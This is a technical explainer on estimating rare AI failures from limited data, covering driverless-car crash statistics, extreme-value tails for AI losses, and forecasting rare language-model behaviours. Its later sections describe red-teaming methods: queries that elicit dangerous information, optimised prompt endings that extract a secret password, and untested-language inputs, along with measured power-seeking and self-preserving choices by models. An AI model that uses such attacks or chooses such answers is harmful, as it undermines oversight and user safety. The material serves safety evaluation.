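Driverless cars are among the best publicly documented AI systems, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which applies to a fleet with no deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. None appeared to be Waymo's fault, and the Dallas crash happened in August, after the period the mileage covers.

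Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human figure of 1.09 deaths is well inside that interval, so Waymo could be much safer than human drivers or more than twice as dangerous. Counting only crashes that Waymo caused would reduce the count to zero and the upper bound to 1.1, but comparing that with the human figure would be unfair to humans, because the human figure includes deaths regardless of which driver was at fault. The human figure is also a national average, while Waymo operates in a few cities. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatalities alone.

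The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That works out to about three crashes where 58 were expected. The interval for three events puts Waymo's true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate. This range spans a factor of 14, but all of it is far below the human rate.

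A count of zero in the same category can be misleading. Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta and lists both as 100% reductions. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so the upper limit of 3.69 crashes is consistent with a reduction of only 63%. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so Waymo's true rate there could be nearly twice the human rate.

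Waymo chose the comparison method, but the crash reports are public, so others can check the results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. That is close to the 82% Waymo reports for its longer record. IIHS also found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

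### When failures cluster or the system changes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company has had more trouble on freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A simple count would record three failures, although the cars met the same hazard and probably made the same mistake. The method also assumes a constant rate, but even hundreds of millions of miles on city streets couldn't show how the cars would handle freeway roadworks.

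Clustering also makes a clean record less informative. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by adding a second unknown, the probability Λ that the next run fails if the last one did. When failures come in bursts, a system with a given failure rate has fewer but longer bursts, so a test is more likely to miss them all. For rare failures, the rule of three becomes approximately:

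p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − Λ))

If Λ is 0.9, bursts last ten runs on average, and 2,000 runs without a failure give a bound of only 1 in 67, compared with 1 in 670 if the runs were independent. Testers cannot estimate Λ from a record with no failures, so they have to justify a value from how the system works or design the test so that runs don't affect one another.

The rate can also change with every update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few miles per release for statistical comparisons. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect on safety, but less so for judging the newest release. Releases can differ greatly, as Claude models did when Anthropic recreated a hacking incident.

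Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an old version's record counts as evidence for a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who began 90% sure. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison with it, and only the new version's own miles can remove the remaining doubt.

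A very long clean record for the old version can even make it harder to show that the new version is safe. The more miles the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is to have been nearly perfect. The worst case is then that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse, and the new version has to drive further to rule this out.

Analysts who use a gamma prior can discount old data more simply, by giving it a weight w between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a *power prior*. If the old version had k₀ events in an exposure of t₀, the posterior is:

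Gamma(a + w × k₀ + k, b + w × t₀ + t)

Suppose the database firm's old agent ran for 10 million hours and its new one has run for 1 million, both without a loss. With a = 1 and b = 0, the 95% upper bound for the new agent is 0.27 losses per million hours if the firm counts all of the old hours, 1.5 if it counts a tenth of them, and 3 if it counts none. The firm could choose the weight by checking how much its failure rate changed after earlier updates, though it would need several updates with enough failures to compare.

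Repeated discounting limits how much evidence a developer can accumulate. Suppose every release has the same exposure, and each update halves the weight of everything before it. The effective record is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … releases, which never exceeds two. Even after decades without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be no lower than after two failure-free releases counted at full weight.

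The formula discounts failures as well as clean hours, which can make a system with a bad history look better after an update. Waymo's freeway record is a reason for caution. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over their handling of construction zones and ramp closures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The regulator said the November incidents happened despite these corrections. An analyst who had dropped the spring failures because Waymo had fixed them would have been too optimistic. A cautious analyst can discount the old clean hours but keep the old failures at full weight until the new version has its own record.

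Developers can also limit harm while they gather evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company deploys a system in stages. Safe operation at each stage supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, and the company expands only as those predictions improve. The first stage still depends on prior confidence, but fewer people are exposed if that confidence is wrong.

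### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The rule of three assumes that someone would have recorded a failure if it had happened, but no one would be left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this biases estimates of extinction risk based on the historical record. ("Anthropic" here refers to how observers' existence limits what they can observe, not to the company.)

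The disagreement is about which probability to use as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. If extinction events occur at rate λ, the probability of surviving for time t is e^(−λt), so survival is evidence for low rates. But if we take the existence of observers as given, the probability of finding a record without extinction is 1 for every λ. The record then provides no evidence about the rate, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

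Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could not have discovered such a catastrophe in our past, but argues that this doesn't bias our estimates. The EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* page lists an earlier critique, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). One argument against the bias is that our existence is evidence of safety, because it was less likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Philosophers often use the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed the alternative, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

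This reply seems right if we assume that a dangerous world and a safe one were equally likely to contain us at the start. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence reject that assumption, so philosophers haven't fully settled the question. The answer makes little practical difference for AI, because a few years without extinction would rule out only very high rates even if they counted fully as evidence. The problem also doesn't arise for catastrophes that leave survivors to record them, including those at the threshold in California's SB 53.

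## Extrapolating severity with extreme-value statistics

The methods so far estimate how often a failure happens. Analysts also need to know how large the harm could be, including harms larger than any on record. Extreme-value statistics extrapolates from the largest recorded events, assuming that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond them. Hydrologists and insurers have long used it, but usually with much longer records than exist for AI.

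### Block maxima and excesses over a threshold

One approach, called *block maxima*, keeps only the largest event of each year. Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943) worked out how such maxima behave. Take the largest of many independent draws from one distribution and rescale it suitably. If its distribution settles into a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape must belong to a single family, the *generalised extreme-value distribution*:

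P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here M is the year's maximum, μ sets the location, σ the scale, and ξ the tail shape. The theorem lets analysts model maxima without knowing the distribution of the individual events, much as the central limit theorem does for averages.

With annual blocks, the block maxima method wastes data because it discards all but the largest loss in each year, even if the second largest was also huge. The years since ChatGPT's release supply only about four annual maxima.

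The other approach uses every event above a high threshold, u. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that, for the same broad class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is in the same units as the loss. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). The two analysts in the first section, who agreed on the average loss but disagreed about the tail, both used this distribution with a threshold of zero. The thin-tailed curve has ξ = 0 and the heavy-tailed one has ξ = 2/3.

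Both approaches estimate the same ξ. Suppose events above the threshold arrive independently at a rate of λ a year. The year's maximum stays below x if no event exceeds x, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of that:

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−λ[1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ))

This is a generalised extreme-value distribution with the same ξ.

### What the tail shape means

If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − β/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and each additional β of loss cuts the probability of exceeding that loss by a factor of about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail eventually follows a power law, and each tenfold increase in loss cuts that probability by a factor of 10^(1/ξ), which is 100 for ξ = 0.5 and 10 for ξ = 1. Many papers instead report α = 1/ξ, which is smaller for heavier tails.

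The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If we divide possible losses into bands of $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and so on, then at ξ = 1 the losses in each band are about ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the band before. Every band therefore adds about the same amount to the mean, and there is no last band. When ξ is above 1, each band adds more than the one before. When ξ is below 1, the contributions shrink, and the average excess over the threshold is β/(1 − ξ).

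Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, even though the world's limited money keeps any real loss finite. They also warn that familiar results can fail or even reverse under these models. For example, an insurer normally needs less capital per policy as it adds independent policies. But with ξ = 1.5, keeping the same small chance of ruin on 100 independent losses takes roughly 100^1.5, or 1,000, times as much money as on one loss, which is ten times as much per policy.

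### Fitting the tail

Stuart Coles's textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001) is the standard guide to fitting these distributions. Analysts who use excesses over a threshold must first choose the threshold. Ordinary events distort the estimate of the tail if the threshold is too low, and too few events remain if it is too high.

A property of the generalised Pareto distribution helps with this choice. If it holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(v − u). Analysts can therefore estimate ξ at a series of thresholds and pick the lowest one above which the estimates stay roughly constant. For power-law tails, a quick way to do this is the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest events:

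ξ ≈ average of ln(Xᵢ / Xₖ) over the k largest events

Here Xₖ is the smallest of the k events. Chen and Wang suggest setting k between 1% and 5% of the record. They show that the estimate for wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta is stable at about 1.2 when the threshold is around the top 5%. At that fraction, getting a dozen exceedances requires a record of about 240 losses.

The next step is to find the ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. The return level for T years, x_T, then follows from setting the expected number of larger events per year to 1/T:

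λ[1 + ξ(x_T − u)/β]^(−1/ξ) = 1/T

x_T = u + (β/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

An estimated return level should be reported with an interval, but a symmetric one is misleading because the true level could be far higher than the estimate but not far lower. A *profile-likelihood* interval need not be symmetric. For each candidate return level, the analyst finds the ξ and β that best fit the data while producing that level. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. A Bayesian analysis instead puts a prior on ξ and β and reports the posterior spread of return levels.

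*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies the procedure to a large record of disasters. It uses the 118 largest economic losses, about 5% of the record, because estimates of ξ are stable around that number. The Bayesian intervals indicate heavy tails for both losses and deaths. Deaths have the heavier tail but still have a finite mean.

### What a dozen events can show

Suppose an insurer of AI agents has a loss above $10 million once every two years on average, and estimates the scale parameter at $10 million. The table shows what three values of ξ imply, in millions of dollars.

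| ξ | Median loss above the threshold | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 29 | 69 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 35 | 131 | 437 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 43 | 283 | 1,800 |

The median losses are almost the same, and the 10-year levels are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. The 100-year levels differ by a factor of four and the 1,000-year levels by a factor of more than 13. The insurer's record mostly covers loss sizes where the three curves are close, so the insurer can't use it to distinguish them.

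A dozen exceedances would take the insurer about 24 years to collect. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is approximately:

(1 + ξ) / √n

With 12 exceedances and a shape estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.43, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 1.35. This range includes both tails with a maximum possible loss and tails with an infinite mean. Narrowing the interval to ±0.3, which is barely enough to separate neighbouring rows of the table, would take 96 exceedances, or 192 years of data.

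Even a heavy tail may not produce an enormous loss among the insurer's 12. If ξ is really 0.8, there is a 24% chance that none of them exceeds $69 million, the 100-year level for ξ = 0.2. A single extreme event can also overturn a fit that looked good, as the Venezuelan rainfall of 1999 did. The problem is less severe for anyone studying a model's worst outputs instead of its worst consequences, because they can collect more samples.

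### Evidence from banks and cyber insurance

Analysts with few losses of their own can borrow a range for ξ from a similar field. Banks, for example, record operational losses, which result from fraud, human error and failed systems. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli (2004) analysed such losses in eight business lines and found values of ξ between about 0.8 and 1.4. Six of the eight were above 1, but only two significantly so.

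Cyber losses seem to have even heavier tails. Chen and Wang cite estimates by Martin Eling and co-authors that correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds infinite-mean tails in most business sectors for losses from 2008 to 2020, and warns that they could make cyber risk uninsurable. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that infinite-mean models fit such losses better overall, but that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real dataset.

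A maximum loss makes the mean finite again, but the mean then depends mostly on that maximum. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with ξ = 1.5. The mean is about $18 million if the largest possible loss is $1 billion, and about $198 million if it is $1 trillion. The median is about $2.8 million in both cases, and a short record of losses would look much the same.

The largest cyber events are too rare to fit a model to them directly. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, started from a published list of 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, only six in the last decade. To get more data, they used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by the event that caused them. They found over 150 smaller events with at least two victims each, which they call "cyber kittens", and four known catastrophes,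 including the CrowdStrike outage.

Henderson and colleagues find that a power law is plausible for the whole range of sizes, with the probability falling by a factor of five to seven for each tenfold increase in size. This implies a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4, close to the other cyber estimates. They expect an event 100 times larger than the biggest of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. They consider such losses catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with those in other lines of insurance.

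Their forecast depends on two uncertain assumptions, that the number of victims approximates economic loss and that small and large events come from the same distribution. They measure size by victims, weighted by how many claims they had for each year, because deductibles and policy limits hide the full economic loss. This proxy is imperfect. All four catastrophes rank among the top ten events by victims, but CDK Global, a catastrophe by cost, ranks only seventh. As for the second assumption, failing to reject a power law for five years of events is weak support for applying it to an event 100 times larger.

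### Pandemics and harm with an upper limit

An event cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, developed a way to fit a heavy tail that accounts for this limit. They collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The mean death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000.

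Their method first stretches the death tolls onto a scale with no upper limit. If L is the smallest toll in the analysis, H is the world population and Y is an epidemic's toll, the transformed toll is:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes the tolls on record. With H at 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 138.7 million. But a toll of 5 billion becomes about 8.1 billion, and Z goes to infinity as Y approaches the world population. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls, then convert the result back to the original scale. The converted distribution has a finite mean, which they call the *shadow mean*.

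The best threshold was about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. Because historical death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb also changed each toll at random by up to 20% and, in a separate test, removed up to seven epidemics. They repeated each test 10,000 times, and the estimates of ξ consistently implied an infinite mean before they applied the limit.

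Álvaro Corral, a physicist and mathematician, objects to both the heavy tail and the treatment of the limit. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he reanalysed the data and found that other distributions fit at least as well, including a truncated log-normal, whose mean is finite. As one diagnostic, Cirillo and Taleb plot the average excess against the threshold and look for a rising line, but Chen and Wang point out that this check doesn't work if the mean is infinite.

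Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, argues that the transformation is arbitrary. It moves most of the probability that the unlimited curve gives to impossible tolls into the range just below the world population, which makes pandemics that kill almost everyone implausibly likely. Corral compared 11 ways of imposing a limit and obtained means between 2.7 million and 29.9 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold. We cannot tell from the epidemic record which is right, because the models differ only for tolls that the record barely covers. Corral thinks this lack of data is the real problem and that an infinite mean distracts from it.

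Cirillo and Taleb defended their approach with Yaneer Bar-Yam in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which responds to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues rather than to Corral. They agree that averages are nearly useless here. For a tail with ξ of about 0.88, they say, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. They argue that the tail parameter is easier to estimate than the mean, and that a heavy tail justifies early precautions even when nobody can forecast the toll.

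This reply supports precaution better than it supports any particular shadow mean. The standard error of 0.52 gives a 95% interval for ξ of roughly 0.6 to 2.6, so we can't tell from the record whether the untransformed mean is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could make it finite. Their tests with altered tolls don't remove this uncertainty, because each altered record is still a version of the same 72 epidemics. They also entered COVID-19, the newest epidemic, at its April 2020 toll of 133,500 deaths, which put it below the threshold, although it later killed millions.

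The method could still be useful for AI losses with a known limit. Clark and colleagues note that an insurer can use the total value it insures as an upper bound. Corral's comparison suggests that the insurer should then try several ways of imposing the bound and report how much the expected loss changes.

### Attempts to measure the severity of AI incidents

Nobody appears to have fitted an extreme-value tail to a record of AI losses in money or lives. The main obstacle is that incident databases rarely contain these figures. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity in ordered categories. They chose a method that needs only the ranking because numerical severity data are often noisy or unavailable. Their results show which kinds of harm are most concentrated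 in a few severe incidents. But categories such as "moderate" and "severe" don't show how many times worse one harm is than another, so analysts cannot use them to extrapolate to a return level.

Turning categories into numbers doesn't solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights each autonomous-vehicle incident by severity. It rates 96% of the incidents as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial", with a weight of 10. A tail fitted to these weights would mainly reflect the choice of 10 instead of, say, 100.

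*RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of news reports about each AI incident, but that number is a poor proxy for harm.

Other researchers choose the tail by judgement. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates losses from a poisoned ranking algorithm, using a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each input. Fines and judgments, for example, range from $4,000 to $14,000. The maximums rule out a heavy tail before the simulation starts. The average simulated annual loss is $55,884, and the 90th percentile is $87,879, only about 1.6 times as much.

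*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) allows for extreme failures. In one example, where a robot replaces older machinery in a warehouse, analysts start with the older machinery's time distribution and add a small probability, ε, that the time comes from a generalised Pareto tail instead. Experts choose ε and the tail's shape parameter, ξ, and the analysts revise both as data arrive. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the revisions to ξ would be slow, since even a dozen extreme failures provide little information about it. Until ξ is better known, analysts would do well to report results for several values, as in the table above.

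Some evidence suggests that the tail is changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that rare, severe events could come to make up most of the expected loss, which would force insurers to hold more capital and charge more for cover.

### When AI losses break the assumptions

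A 100-year return level makes sense only if the process behind the losses stays stable. For AI, it is better read as the loss with about a 1% chance of being exceeded this year, because nobody expects today's systems to be in use for a century. Even that figure can go out of date quickly. If wider use of agents doubles the insurer's rate of large losses to one a year, the 100-year level for ξ = 0.5 rises from $131 million to $190 million, even though the severity distribution hasn't changed.

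Severity can change too. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* tests for this by estimating ξ over time, and finds no clear change. AI records are too short for a similar test. Taleb and colleagues raise the same problem for pandemics, arguing that global travel has made the historical intervals between them a poor guide to current risk.

The standard formulas also assume independent events, so analysts need to combine losses with a common cause before fitting. Henderson and colleagues did this when they grouped more than 5,000 claims into events. Without this step, a faulty update that cost 10,000 businesses $5,000 each, or $50 million in total, would not appear above the $10 million threshold.

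The hardest assumption to defend is that severe events arise from the same mechanism as moderate ones. Suppose 99% of the insurer's losses above $10 million come from ordinary agent errors, with ξ = 0 and a scale of $10 million. The other 1% come from agents that spread through many customers' systems and cost about $1 billion each time. A sample of a dozen losses has an 89% chance of including only ordinary errors. A model fitted to that sample would put the 1,000-year level at about $72 million, even though a $1 billion loss would occur about once every 200 years.

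Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such breaks. He analyses how AI systems might jump from one state to another when a parameter crosses a threshold, and under what conditions these jumps are associated with heavy-tailed outcomes. He also notes that there is little empirical data on AI risk, so it isn't clear how often real systems behave this way.

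The assumption that small failures are informative about large ones is more plausible for some AI failures than for others. An agent that deletes one customer's database could delete a thousand through the same fault, so records of small deletions are of some use in estimating large ones. Claims over false chatbot answers seem much less useful for estimating attacks that kill more than 50 people.

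## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from small test sets

A test set usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory to forecast failures at deployment scale from these smaller test sets. The method estimates how close the worst deployment queries will come to causing a failure, even if no test query has caused one.

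### From test queries to a forecast

A single answer shows only whether a query caused the failure on that occasion. Jones and colleagues instead use the query's *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in testing might have a p of one in a million or one in fifty. The highest values of p among the test queries indicate what to expect from a larger set.

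The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries.
2. Measure p for each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Estimate the fraction S of all queries that would score higher than each of the ten highest-scoring test queries. The usual estimate for the i-th highest is i/(m + 1). Then fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
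5. Extend the line to rarer queries. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back to a probability.

Using the straight line amounts to assuming that the scores have a tail shape of ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with scaling laws for model training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises.

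Suppose p is one in a million for the query at the top 1-in-100 level and one in 10,000 at the 1-in-1,000 level. If p kept rising a hundredfold at each step, it would reach 1 at the 1-in-100,000 level and then exceed 1, which is impossible. The score ψ avoids this because equal steps in ψ shrink −ln p by a constant proportion, here a third for every tenfold increase in rarity, so p approaches 1 without passing it.

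| Rarity of the query | −ln p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If p at the 1-in-1,000 level were three times as high, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 level would be 6.1% instead of 1.7%, and if p were a third as high, the forecast would be 0.3%. Using ten points instead of two helps, but with 1,000 test queries, those ten points only cover rarities from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

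Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n deployment queries. In the example, it is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has a p above 10%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In the example, it is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 73% for a million.

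The aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is much higher than the worst-query risk because the small failure probabilities of many queries add up. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss most of this risk.

The second step, measuring p, can take a lot of compute. If the failure is one exact sentence, the model's token probabilities give p in a single pass. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating their total probability by sampling takes millions of answers when p is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that these forecasts could use more efficient estimates of p for single queries.

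### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 pieces of dangerous information. For each piece, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit it. They used up to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of up to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the values of p they measured. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all of the test scores, so ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail.

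When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of its worst-query forecasts were that close. It underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

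The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error in p itself was below 0.02, so the largest misses probably involved very small probabilities. The method is therefore probably less reliable for deciding whether p is one in a billion or one in a trillion than for checking whether it will exceed 50%.

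In a smaller experiment closer to that second use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When p stayed below 50% in testing but exceeded it in the larger set, the method predicted the increase above 50% in 75% of cases.

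They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options might not reflect what it would do with real tools.

All of these experiments used Claude models from 2024, which are now several generations old. They also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, whereas forecasting failures across a billion queries from a test of a thousand would require six.

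Two later papers tested the approach on other data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 queries into a 30% test set and a 70% deployment set, and reliably approximated the chance that the worst deployment query would exceed various thresholds. This was a much easier test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. The queries also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so versions of the same query may have been in both sets.

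Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less accurate forecasts with real user prompts than Jones and colleagues got with generated queries. Using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. One possible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, while real users write more varied prompts.

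### Dangerous inputs missing from the test set

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into several parts, one of which is chance variation in the ten highest scores. This variation would cause errors even if the true tail were perfectly straight. It tends to make forecasts too high, because the highest test scores are usually rarer than the formula in step 4 assumes. Their calculations imply that if the line in the worked example were exactly right, a forecast from 1,000 test queries would typically put the 1-in-100,000 query at about 6% instead of 1.7%. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

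The tail may also be curved. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The most dangerous error occurs when a small group of high-risk inputs is absent from the test set but present in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language that the developer's safety training didn't cover, and the model complies with each of these queries half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten. If the test set contains none, the fitted line would describe only the other queries and might forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7%, when the true value is 50%.

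Fitting a better curve can't solve this problem, because scores on the common inputs may contain no information about the rare group. A larger test set helps only if it is large enough to include the group. Developers can also search for such groups, for example by testing every language or file type separately, but this works only for groups they think of.

### Training models to fail predictably

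Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They aim to produce a model whose worst failures fall on the line extrapolated from its ordinary test scores.

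A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise an input's risk score.

In the first of the two main experiments, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% had endings generated by an optimisation algorithm to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so a test set of 96 usually had none and a deployment set of 1,920 had about three.

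The table shows how many times smaller each method made the squared error of the forecast on new inputs.

| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | below 6 | 6 |
| Training only to reduce risk or raise return | below 6 | 15 |
| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures, then correcting the forecast | about 75 | 52 |

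A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about eight times smaller. The training also made the models safer, lowering the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks did. In the grid, training for predictability alone was no better than ordinary training, and its advantage appeared only after both forecasts were corrected (52 against 26).

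A model's risk score can fall without the model becoming safer. The score in the password experiment covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, while the trained model never leaked it. On the toxic WildChat prompts, however, their first training runs made the models' replies collapse. Gentler training kept the models working normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

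A more basic limit is that the rare group has to be present in the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models on new passwords and layouts, but not on new kinds of attack or trap. A developer who has never thought of a dangerous group of inputs probably can't train the model to fail predictably on it. Training also requires scores for deployment-sized sets, so the method saves money mainly when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests.

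### New users and determined attackers

The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it when this assumption is false. Users may find new uses for a more capable model, and the rarest queries are the most sensitive to such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

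In the password experiment, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test sets contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets contained the others. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but this required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer may not have before release.

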